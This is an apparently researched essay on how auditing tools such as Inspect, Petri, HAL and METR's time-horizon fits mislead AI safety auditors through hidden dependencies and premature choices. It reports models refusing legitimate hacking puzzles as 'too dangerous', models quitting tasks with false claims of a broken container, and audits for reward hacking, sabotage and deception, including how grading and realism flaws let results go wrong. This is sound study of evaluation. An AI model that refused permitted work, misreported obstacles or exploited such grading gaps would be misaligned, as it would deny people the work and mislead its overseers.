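# How the design of interpretability and evaluation tools leads experts to wrong judgements about AI safety

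## What auditors see, and how a tool can mislead them

In an AI safety audit, an auditor examines an AI model, called the target model, to judge what harm it could do or help others do. AI companies audit their own models before release, and government institutes and outside researchers also carry out audits. One round of testing can produce thousands of conversations, some as long as a short book, so auditors depend on software to run the tests, score the answers, pick out passages worth reading and draw the charts.

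Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have spent decades tracing users' mistakes to the design of their software. Auditors' tools can be studied the same way. If a tool's design misleads an auditor, a dangerous model may pass the audit or a harmless one may fail it.

### From a run to a verdict

An audit begins with a run, in which software gives the target model a task and lets it work. The run produces a transcript, which records the messages and actions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says a transcript can include prompts, replies, written reasoning, commands and their results, timestamps, and error codes. A scoring step then reduces the transcript to a number or a label. Some tools instead report a reading of the model's internal activity. A display shows the auditor part of this material,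 and the auditor infers something about the model from it. That inference informs a verdict, such as that the model is too weak at hacking to need special safeguards.

Almost every step loses information, sometimes including the part that mattered. For example, Dubois and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran models on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. They scored each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the scores were unexpectedly low. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models were poor hackers. When the team read some of the failed attempts, they found models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway through. Refusals probably lowered the scores, and a model that refuses a request may comply when a user words it differently.

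A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of the refusals, because the models worded them in different ways. The team then had another language model read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. A model used this way is called a judge model, and judge models now do much of the reading in AI audits.

### The tools

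An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on test tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. UK AISI maintains a widely used one, Inspect. Someone has to decide how to count attempts where the run or the scoring fails. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions. The model answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. On the third, the scoring code crashes, and on the fourth, the judge model's output contains no readable grade. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect leaves the last two questions out of the count and reports an accuracy of one half. Suppose instead that the third question failed while the model was still working, and that the person running the test had turned on a setting named "score_on_error". Inspect would then grade the unfinished work, and if that work counted as incorrect, the reported accuracy would be one third,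 even though the model's ability is the same.

Transcript viewers let auditors read the transcripts behind a score, and search, sort and filter them. Since nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, these viewers increasingly come with judge models that flag the ones worth opening. What gets flagged depends on settings such as a confidence cut-off. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a review system in which several models examine each transcript and rate their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10. The reported results include only detections with an average confidence of 5 or more. A different cut-off could give a different count from the same transcripts.

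Automated auditing systems also show auditors the conversation. The main example is Petri. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in October 2025 and later transferred it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops evaluation software. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

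Petri involves three language models: a target, an investigator agent that uses auditing tools on it, and a judge. The agent, which Petri's documentation calls "the auditor", receives a "seed instruction", a short description in plain English of a scenario and what to probe for. It plays the user, writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. If the target refuses something, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another approach. The judge then reads the transcript, including abandoned branches. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the judge quotes relevant passages before writing its summary, because judges invented fewer details when they had to quote first. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scoring scales, each running from 1 to 10.

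Those scores depend partly on which model is judging. Anthropic used five models in turn as investigator agent and as judge, across 14 target models and 111 seeds. As a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as better behaved than the other judges did. In preliminary experiments, scores also varied when the same judge rated the same transcript twice, with a correlation typically between 0.75 and 0.85 between the two sets of scores.

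At the end of an audit, a person sees a list of seeds with their scores and a transcript for each. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the viewer opens on the target's view, which contains exactly what the target saw. The investigator agent's messages are labelled there as the user's, and its reasoning and tool calls appear only when the reader switches to another view. The judge also supplies highlights with links into the transcript, which Meridian Labs intends to let a reader follow the audit without opening the whole transcript. Anthropic found that such links sped up reading dramatically. This helps with so much text, but a reader who goes from link to link sees only the passages the judge picked and will not come across what it missed.

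Interpretability displays show activity inside the target model. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so software breaks them down into "features", patterns that seem to go with a topic or a behaviour. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature. An auditor may see a ranked list of labels, a set of example texts, or a graph of which features influence which. These displays are appealing because they might reveal something absent from the model's words, such as that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

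### Where a wrong verdict comes from

An auditor can reach a wrong verdict because the method does not measure what it is supposed to measure, because the software carries out a sound method incorrectly, or because the auditor misreads correct output.

Anthropic used a flawed method when testing whether models would report a company's wrongdoing on their own initiative. The investigator agent sometimes gave the target the role of an ordinary assistant, and the target raised its concern with the user and waited for instructions. The agent then asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know. A target that acted on these questions was following instructions, so its behavior didn't show whether it would act independently.

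Realism raises a similar doubt, since a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied a "realism win rate", which reflects how hard it is to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real interactions. In audits for reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task), the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the investigator agent had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, so the poor realism may have had little effect on that measurement, but it could still affect measurements of other behaviours.

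Faulty execution is a more mundane problem. The container, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs, can crash partway through, or the scoring code can have a bug. Some of Inspect's scorers look for the answer in a particular pattern and mark the response incorrect if the pattern is missing, so if an evaluator asks for answers in one format and searches for another, the scorer will mark right answers wrong. In Petri, the investigator agent can malfunction. When Anthropic used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the investigator, it mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts.

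People can misread a tool's results even when the tool works correctly. Anthropic's published charts of Petri results score each behaviour from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 for deception is the average of the judge's ratings over a wide range of scenarios, many of which don't try to provoke deception, so it doesn't mean that the model deceives one time in ten. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. The charts also use a different horizontal scale for each behaviour, so a longer bar in one chart can represent a smaller number than a shorter bar in another. A high score is bad for most behaviours but good for a few, such as "admirable". The notes beside the charts explain all of this, but readers who skip them can still misread the charts.

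Usability, meaning how well a tool's design suits the work people do with it, affects both misreading and faulty execution. It affects execution because many software faults begin when someone chooses the wrong setting, and a better design could catch the mistake or at least make its effect obvious. The mismatched answer format is a mistake of this kind. Usability helps much less with a bad method. A better interface can't turn a leading question into a fair test, although a good transcript viewer may help someone notice that the question was leading.

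A zero in a results table can mean that the model tried and failed, refused, or gave the right answer in the wrong format, and the auditor often cannot tell which. Inspect has a separate label for attempts that left nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a detected refusal. But that label also counts as zero, and by default the step that combines repeated attempts at a question converts it to a plain zero before Inspect calculates the summary figures. Auditors can still find the distinction in the individual records.

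Even with the transcript, an auditor cannot always tell why a model failed. Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task while claiming that it was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the container. If the container was broken, the score is worthless. If it was working, the model gave up on a task it might have solved, and the score understates its ability. The transcripts could look much the same in both cases, so the auditor may have to test the container to find out which happened.

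Meridian Labs sensibly advises users of Petri to look first at the scales that rate the audit itself, such as whether the investigator agent failed to set up a coherent scenario or whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Its guide warns that target scores from a failed audit reflect noise. But the same judge model produces all the ratings, so a judge that misunderstood the conversation may well have missed the failure too. The guide tells users to check the transcript when a rating looks poor, but this won't lead them to check a failed audit that the judge rated as a success.

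### A vocabulary for faults in design

In 1989 Thomas Green, a researcher in human-computer interaction, proposed a vocabulary for describing what is wrong with a tool, which he called the "cognitive dimensions of notations". Each of the roughly fourteen dimensions describes a property of a notation or tool that makes mental work easier or harder. In 1996 he and Marian Petre applied them at length to visual programming languages.

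Blackwell and Green (2002), in *Notational Systems*, trace the idea to a system for dictating computer programs, meant for people who could not use their hands. The speech recognition worked well, but Green was sure the system would fail because it required a program to be dictated in order from start to finish, while programmers start in the middle and keep changing what they have written. He could not explain this problem using the standard theories of the day.

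Five of the dimensions matter most for auditing tools.

A *hidden dependency* is an important link between two things that is invisible to the user. Spreadsheets are full of them. Green and Blackwell (1998), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts*, give the example of a shopping sheet in which one formula multiplies the unit price by the quantity and another uses the result to calculate the total. Nothing in the unit-price cell indicates that the total depends on it. A user can search for the link, but long chains make this tedious, and people start to guess and hope. Inspect Scout, a transcript-analysis tool, also has a hidden dependency. One of its functions, which prepares a transcript for a judge model to read, removes system messages by default (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*). Those messages contain the target's standing instructions, so the judge's opinion can depend on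 an omission that its output may not show.

*Visibility* is how easily a user can bring the parts of a system into view. Blackwell and Green describe a central-heating controller with a button that copies one day's settings to the next. Afterwards the householder has no easy way to check what the button did.

*Premature commitment* means having to choose before the necessary information is available. For example, diners in a canteen may have to pick up their cutlery before they have seen the food.

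*Viscosity* is the amount of work it takes to change an earlier decision. Changing American spelling to British by hand throughout a long document means making the same small correction hundreds of times. A single change can also force others, as when inserting a figure near the beginning means renumbering every later figure and correcting every reference to it. In an informal trial, Green and Petre timed an experienced user making the same planned modification to a rocket-flight program in three programming languages. It took 63 seconds in Basic, a text language, and 194 and 508 seconds in the visual languages Prograph and LabVIEW. In LabVIEW, the user had to move boxes around and reconnect wires. A single trial cannot give a reliable ratio, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

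*Error-proneness* is the degree to which a design makes slips and misreadings likely and does little to protect against them. For example, people swap digits when they copy long account numbers, so banks add a check digit that lets the computer reject most of the mistakes.

None of these properties is good or bad in itself, and improving one usually makes another worse. The copy button on the heating controller lowers viscosity by saving the householder from entering the same times day after day, but it also makes the device much harder to explain. Styles in a word processor lower viscosity too, because one change to the heading style updates every heading in the document. But they also create a hidden dependency, since that change may alter pages the user had forgotten about.

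Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on what the user is doing. Blackwell and Green distinguish six kinds of activity, including copying information from one place to another, searching for a known item, and exploring to find out how something works. High viscosity does serious harm to exploration, because the user changes things all the time, but hardly matters in copying, where the user has no reason to change anything. Hidden dependencies are tolerable in small exploratory jobs, where the user can remember the links, but harmful when the user has to modify an existing structure.

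Auditing is mostly exploration. Auditors seldom know at the start what a dangerous behaviour will look like in a given model. They read some transcripts, form a suspicion, adjust the test or the scoring rule, and look again. Both Anthropic and Dubois and colleagues describe the work in roughly these terms. Early choices therefore need to be easy to revise. According to Green and Blackwell, the worst trouble arises when premature commitment is combined with viscosity, because the user has to guess early and then finds that correcting the guess is too much work. An auditor in that position may keep the bad guess. An audit of thousands of transcripts is also far too large for anyone to keep its hidden links in mind.

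An auditing tool should not make everything easy to change. Once an auditor moves from exploring to comparing two models, the scoring rule has to stay fixed. Meridian Labs warns that changing the rubric between runs invalidates the comparison, and that anyone who refines it should apply the new version to every side. This requirement deliberately adds viscosity, or resistance to change, though Petri reduces the work by letting users rescore old transcripts without repeating the conversations. Green and Blackwell argue more generally that high viscosity may be desirable in safety-critical systems, where easy changes let a small slip do great damage. In an audit, someone who can easily change the scoring rule after seeing the results might also settle on the rule that gives the expected answer.

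Cognitive dimensions have limits too. Blackwell and Green present them as aids to discussion and admit that the definitions are informal and overlap in places. A reviewer can use the list to find suspected faults in a tool, either by checking the tool against it or by giving users a questionnaire based on it. But finding out how often a fault leads to a wrong verdict requires experiments with people.

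### Who has been studied

Few of those experiments have involved professional safety auditors. Researchers have mostly studied data scientists, who know statistics and machine learning but do not judge dangerous capabilities as their job, and lay participants, who are easy to recruit in large numbers. In newer work, the investigator is often an AI agent instead of a person.

Research on working auditors tends not to examine whether their tools mislead them. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools and reports interviews with 35 people from 24 organisations who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. Many of the tools were for evaluating systems, while far fewer helped with discovering harms or communicating results. Practitioners often adapted existing software or wrote their own. The interviews covered needs and obstacles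 but did not test whether anyone had drawn a wrong conclusion from a tool. Participants also included journalists, lawyers and civil servants, and their concerns ranged well beyond the dangers of the most capable models.

How well results from other groups apply to safety auditors depends on the type of error. A lay participant might misread the direction of Petri's scales, but an auditor who knows the tool well will not. Expertise helps much less when a link is missing from the screen, because the expert has nothing to notice. AI agents usually receive a tool's output as text, so their mistakes can show that information was missing or misleading, but reveal little about how a person would interpret the chart.

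## Hidden dependencies in evaluation software

The accuracy figure from an evaluation harness can depend on the library that served the model, the code that graded the answers, and the versions of both, but the results page rarely shows any of these. When something goes wrong, the page usually still shows a number, often one that looks reasonable.

Researchers have found such faults by tracing scores back through code, logs and databases. None of them studied readers, so their work shows how far a score was off but not how many people believed it. Most of the affected tests measure ability at ordinary tasks, such as customer service, rather than dangerous behaviour, but safety tests run on the same kinds of software and can have the same faults.

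### From installation to results page

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 open-source harnesses and divided an evaluation into five stages: setting up the software, specifying the test, running the model, assessing its answers and reporting the results. To find out where users have trouble, the researchers collected the issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) filed on the harnesses' GitHub pages. Of 19,638 issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model that largely agreed with their labels classified the rest. The specification stage, where a harness connects to models, datasets and judge models that other people maintain, accounted for 41.4% of the 16,560 issues.

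Many of the issues are requests for a missing feature or better documentation, and the count treats a small annoyance and a serious bug alike, so that figure doesn't measure how often scores are wrong. Errors in scoring code made up only 8.3%. But users can only report what they notice. They will report a crash within hours but may never report a wrong score that looks right.

Only 12 of the 57 harnesses offer a container image, a packaged copy of the software with everything it needs, so two auditors can install the same harness and get different libraries. Some software also keeps running when a part is missing. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a test of AI models in emergency medicine that draws on a collection of 370 medical conditions. When the full collection was unavailable, an early version silently used only five. The set-up also includes network access, and in 2026 AI laboratories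 ran tests that were not isolated from outside networks in the way the operators believed.

Small details of format can affect a model's test score. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a model trained on conversations with particular markers for each speaker may fail dramatically if the harness sends it plain text. With Google's Gemma models, even the handling of the token that marks the start of a sentence can shift scores a lot. Evaluators choose some of these settings on purpose, but others are software defaults that nobody thinks about. In tests of agents, the instructions may also leave out a file path that the grader expects, so the score partly measures whether the model guessed the path.

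A configuration file does not always show how the software calculated a score. COMET, a tool that scores machine translations, lets users choose a mathematical function called "sparsemax" for one step of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues found that two of its models accepted this setting in the configuration file but used the default function, "softmax".

When an evaluation is run, its score can depend on the software that serves the model. In LM Eval, a widely used harness, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions with one serving library and 0.070 with another. The two libraries split text into tokens and generated answers in incompatible ways. An auditor who saw only the 0.070 could have concluded that the model had almost no factual knowledge.

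Scoring code can also contain plain mistakes. A function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library was meant to calculate "intersection over union", which compares the region a model marks in an image with the true region by dividing their overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The function instead divided the overlap by the area of the true region alone, so it ignored any area the model had marked wrongly. The scores looked plausible, and a user found the error by checking them against another implementation.

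Implausible scores can also go unnoticed for a while. LM Eval once gave Llama 3.1 8B scores near 1.0 on every summarisation task in the LongBench collection. The measure, ROUGE-L, reflects how closely a summary follows the wording of a reference summary, so the model would have had to reproduce the references almost word for word. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published ones.

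A scoring rule that works on one dataset may fail on another. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and the right answer to its ambiguous questions is "unknown". LM Eval's code for BBQ assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always at the same positions in a list. When someone ran it on a dataset with a different layout, it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers. An auditor measuring a model's bias could not have detected this from the results page.

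Most of these details are missing by the reporting stage. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) quantify the uncertainty of their scores, and only 5 (8.8%) alert users when a score drops between runs. Without an uncertainty range, readers cannot tell whether a model's small lead reflects ability or luck. The range normally covers only random variation, so it would not reveal a faulty grader. Running more tests with the same grader would only narrow the range around the wrong score.

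### Half the episodes went ungraded

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, is the clearest example of a hidden dependency leading to a wrong conclusion. Its developers had argued for more rigorous evaluation. They built a shared harness to remove common bugs and published full logs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used those logs to recompute parts of the ranking without running any model.

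In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's tests, a model changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it under two agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model work in several steps or use tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to the benchmark, while HAL's Generalist scaffold could take on many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. Readers could reasonably conclude that using a general-purpose agent greatly reduces accuracy.

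The gap came from the grading. TAU-bench grades an episode, meaning one attempt at a task, only after it has formally ended, by comparing the final state of the database with the correct state. An episode ends when the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. Generalist finished its work, sent a closing message and quit. Because the customer had not asked for this message, the simulation usually did not answer it with the stop signal, and in those cases the grader never ran. HAL then stored the episode with a reward of zero, as it would a failure.

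Liu found that the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's. Liu graded the rest by replaying the agent's recorded actions on a fresh copy of the database and applying TAU-bench's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the 13-point gap between them.

The corrected score of 0.43 is not a pure measure of ability either, because most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only looks up information. TAU-bench passes an agent on these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent can pass without accomplishing much. Tool-Calling benefited from the same rule, so the comparison is fair. On tasks that required a change to the database, where doing nothing counts as a failure, Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 newly passing episodes on those tasks contained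 the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

The scaffolds tied overall, but the results differed between models. After the regrading, Generalist was still 11 points behind with OpenAI's o3 and 11 points ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, which is too little to interpret when each model had only one or two runs. The regrading removes the evidence for a large general penalty, but it does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

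In a test of dangerous abilities, the same fault would make a model look safer than it is. If a model broke into a simulated server but ended the session in a way that didn't trigger the grader, the results page would show a failed attack.

### Costs, logs and re-grades

HAL also reports the cost of each run, and many of those figures were too high. A call to a model passes through several layers of software, and HAL's logging library can record the same call at two of them. When it did, HAL counted the call's tokens twice. Whether this happened depended on the scaffold and the company providing the model. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the right one. HAL listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although the calls had cost $74.99. Either would be a believable price for fifty tasks. The uneven doubling changes which agents seem to be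 good value, whereas doubling every cost would have kept their order the same.

HAL's logs also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. TAU-bench keeps a list of every action carried out on the database. To grade an episode, it resets the database and carries out the reference solution, which adds the solution's actions to the same list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution.

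Auditors often check the records when a score looks suspicious. Here the records could have misled them further, because they appeared to show competent work by an agent that had done none. The records misled Liu too. The first version of the audit identified graded episodes by looking for the grader's actions at the end of each record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes in which those actions were in the middle. Liu later published a correction.

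Changes to grading code can also alter how models rank. Tau2-bench, a related benchmark, lets users re-grade saved transcripts with newer code so that old and new results remain comparable. In release 1.0.1, its developers corrected the grading of banking tasks and warned users that earlier and later scores were not comparable. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Release 1.0.0 had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without such a warning. When Liu re-graded four older airline files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places.

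Re-grading wrongly lowered the scores of four files of telecom tasks by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The files came from runs in a "solo" mode, which needs its own environment. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name, and the agent in these files had a slightly different one. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer-side tools, and every recorded action that used them failed on replay. It printed a warning for each of these actions but no error, and still produced scores. A similar file with the recognised agent name kept its original score, which confirms that the name check was at fault.

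### Sensible parts that don't fit together

Each of these errors came from code that looked reasonable. Adding up every logged call is a natural way to avoid missing one. It makes sense to grade an episode when it ends, and running the reference solution in the real environment gives the most faithful picture of the correct result. Continuing after a failed action lets people re-score old files after the tools have changed. Liu argues that someone reviewing any single component would probably have approved it.

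The problems arose where components written by different people met. Whoever wrote Generalist had no obvious reason to suspect that a closing message could switch off the grading, and whoever wrote TAU-bench's list of actions would not necessarily have expected another team to publish it as a record of the agent's behaviour. The cognitive dimensions framework calls these hidden dependencies. They are hidden from the developers as well as the auditor, so asking the developers whether their part works may not uncover them.

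Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, report a similar mismatch in a harness they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research. They wrote one part in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part masked the verdict from the other, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. They missed the fault when they tested the parts separately, when they tested them together and when they inspected the output. They found it only after a forensic search of the database. This is a single harness, but it shows that ordinary software testing can miss such an error.

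HealthCraft had several faults. The test gives an attempt zero reward if it misses any safety-critical criterion, such as not giving a blood thinner to a patient who may have a tear in the aorta. When the evaluator checked the details of a model's actions, it silently dropped some of the qualifying conditions. According to Dent, this made some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy, so a model could get zero however safely it behaved. But the old evaluator was too lenient overall, because when Dent re-scored the old transcripts with the repaired evaluator, 602 verdicts changed from satisfied to unsatisfied and only 9 changed the other way.

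Dent fixed this fault together with five others, including the silent fallback to five conditions. Claude Opus 4.6's average reward then fell from 0.730 to 0.634, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546. Claude was still ahead, by 0.09 instead of 0.47, although Dent describes this as a change in which model looks stronger. According to Dent, the faulty tools hurt GPT-5.4 more because it used the parameter names exactly as the tool descriptions gave them, while Claude adapted after reading the error messages. That is plausible, but Dent made all the repairs together and cannot say how much each contributed.

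### METR's time horizons

A hidden dependency can also enter after the scoring, in the statistics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring "time horizons". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR prioritises measurements that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so an error in these figures could affect a judgement about safety.

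To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the probability of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $p$ equals one half when $t$ equals $h$. The number $\beta$ determines how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

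That is what METR intended, but until 3 March 2026 the software also subtracted a penalty of $\beta^2$ from the quantity it was maximising. Such penalties are a common way to stop a statistical model from fitting random noise, so the extra term would not look strange in the code. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to make the 50% horizon too short for weak models and too long for strong ones. Most of the tasks a strong model attempts are shorter than its horizon, so its results on them determine the short end of the curve, and a flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

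Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. It generally raised the 80% horizons, which METR calculates as $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In this formula, a steeper curve gives a longer 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon, $h$, stays the same.

METR then looked for other assumptions that affected the results. In one check, the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Some failures on very easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply. This was a property of the curve METR had chosen, not a bug, but few people reading a graph of time horizons would guess that better performance could lower a model's figure.

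The correction is small compared with the uncertainty METR reports, which often extends to half or double the estimate. METR attributes most of this uncertainty to the limited number and range of tasks. However, the published ranges leave out errors in the estimates of how long each task takes people. When METR has no timings for a task, it uses a researcher's estimate, and it calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It suspects that these errors make the 50% horizons of the most capable models too long, but cannot say by how much.

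Each point on METR's graph also depends on decisions by METR's staff, who choose a scaffold for each model, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and sometimes repair the tasks. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have exploited a loophole, and several reviewers decide whether to re-score them. METR publishes a description of this process, along with its analysis code and data, and recorded the March correction in a dated list of updates, but a reader who sees the graph copied into a presentation doesn't see this information.

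### Checks that would expose the errors

Liu proposes several easy checks. A leaderboard should report the fraction of episodes that the grader actually graded. If HAL had shown "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" for Generalist, readers would have known to ask about the other half. A harness should calculate costs from only the outermost record of each call, which tracing software calls the "root span". It should also print the ratio of the total cost over all records to the total over root spans. A ratio of exactly two would be an obvious sign of double counting.

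Evaluation software should label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. Guessing who took an action from its position does not work, as Liu's own first audit showed. The grader should also run the reference solution in a separate environment, or at least write its actions to a separate list.

Evaluators should report the exact version of the grading code and task data behind each score. If they re-grade old transcripts, they should also publish a comparison of the scores before and after, as the tau2-bench developers did for the banking tasks. Since version 2.0.0, the tau2-bench developers have also kept old and new results on separate tabs and warned readers not to compare them. The software should stop if too many tool results differ on replay, instead of printing warnings and a score.

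These checks would help people who read a leaderboard today, but many people work from copies, so Liu also suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive of logs. The response to the three HAL errors shows why this is needed. Liu reported them on 3 September 2026, and on 7 October a maintainer replied that the HAL team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, some costs are overstated, Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and readers should remove the grader's actions before analysing the records.

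This response was quick and honest, but on 3 November the archives were unchanged and the team had not recalculated the costs. Someone who had downloaded the logs in August would still have the faulty records and no warning. Liu had also reported the underlying faults to the developers of TAU-bench and tau2-bench, who had not replied. A volunteer had written a fix for the solo-mode check, but the developers had not yet adopted it.

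The checks would also miss many errors. The grader had processed all of BBQ's misclassified answers, so the fraction of answers graded would have been 100%. Readers given the version of METR's analysis code would have known which code produced a time horizon, but not that the code contained an unintended penalty.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a failure involving the same TAU-bench function that put the grader's actions into HAL's logs. The function carries out the reference solution and returns a correct verdict, but it does not restore the database to the state in which the agent left it. TAU-bench's own software uses the verdict and does not read the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the harness was comparing the reference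 solution with itself, and nearly every episode passed.

Chen ran four agents on 30 retail tasks, for 4,320 episodes in total, and the harness recorded a correct database in 4,194 of them. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 were correct. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay seems reliable, since all 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character.

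The error inflated the agents' success rates by different amounts, from 24 to 34 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, but its lead was too small to be meaningful. After the correction, it dropped to third, behind Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. The corrected scores show a meaningful gap between DeepSeek and both Qwen models, which the error had hidden, but none between the two Qwen models.

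Reporting the graded fraction would not have revealed any of this, because every episode had a grade. A separate environment for the reference solution would have prevented the error, but a separate list of actions would not. To catch such faults more generally, Chen tests the grader on cases with known answers. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing and says goodbye must fail on a task that requires a change to the database. In Chen's faulty harness, that agent passed. Gilda and Gilda would probably have found their error in the same way if they had run a script designed to fail and looked up its result in the database.

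Chen combined these tests with checks on whether grading alters the database, then introduced faults to see how many the whole set would catch. It caught 54 of 57 combinations of a fault and a test environment. All three misses involved a grader that hid its own internal errors, which made the relevant check record "not applicable" instead of a failure. Chen designed all the faults, so the result does not indicate how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method did not transfer when Chen tried to apply it to a second, independently built benchmark.

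## Choices that tools demand before the evidence is in

HAL unintentionally left half of an agent's episodes ungraded, but auditors choose many of the other influences on a score deliberately, usually before the target model has answered any questions.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. The auditor must first decide whether the model will pick from a list of options or write its own answer. Then the auditor needs a scoring rule, which could look for an option letter, search for certain words or use a judge model. If the audit has to end in a pass or a fail, someone must set the threshold. The auditor must also choose whether to send the questions straight to the model or run it inside an agent scaffold. In an automated audit with Petri, the auditor also writes the description of the behaviour that the investigator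 agent works from.

These are sensible things to decide, but the auditor has to decide them while knowing very little about how this model behaves. The cognitive dimensions framework calls this premature commitment. For example, Dubois and colleagues searched their transcripts for words such as "sorry" and learned only afterwards that the models worded most refusals differently.

### How a first guess becomes permanent

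Some of these choices are easier to revise than others. Changing a pass threshold takes a moment, since the scores stay the same. Changing the scoring rule usually means regrading the saved transcripts. A new answer format, scaffold or behaviour description requires new answers from the model, so the auditor has to pay for the whole run again. The auditor also has to rerun any other models already tested with the old settings.

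Auditors are less likely to revise a choice that a tool makes by default, because the default hides the fact that there was a choice. An evaluation harness that comes with a prompt template and a scoring rule will produce a score even if the auditor never considered the alternatives, and if the score is believable, the auditor has no reason to go back and consider them.

The effects of a wrong setting can remain in a study's data even after the researcher finds the mistake. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) planned to let models write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) when answering directly and 2,048 when working inside a scaffold, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 everywhere. Gringras later excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had reached the output limit. The study had collected more than 60,000 answers by the end, and Gringras kept them and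 reported the error.

Researchers have rerun models with different settings to measure how much such choices can change a score. They did not watch auditors choose, so their results don't show how often auditors choose badly.

### Reversing a comparison between two models

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often ordinary settings change which of two models looks safer. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

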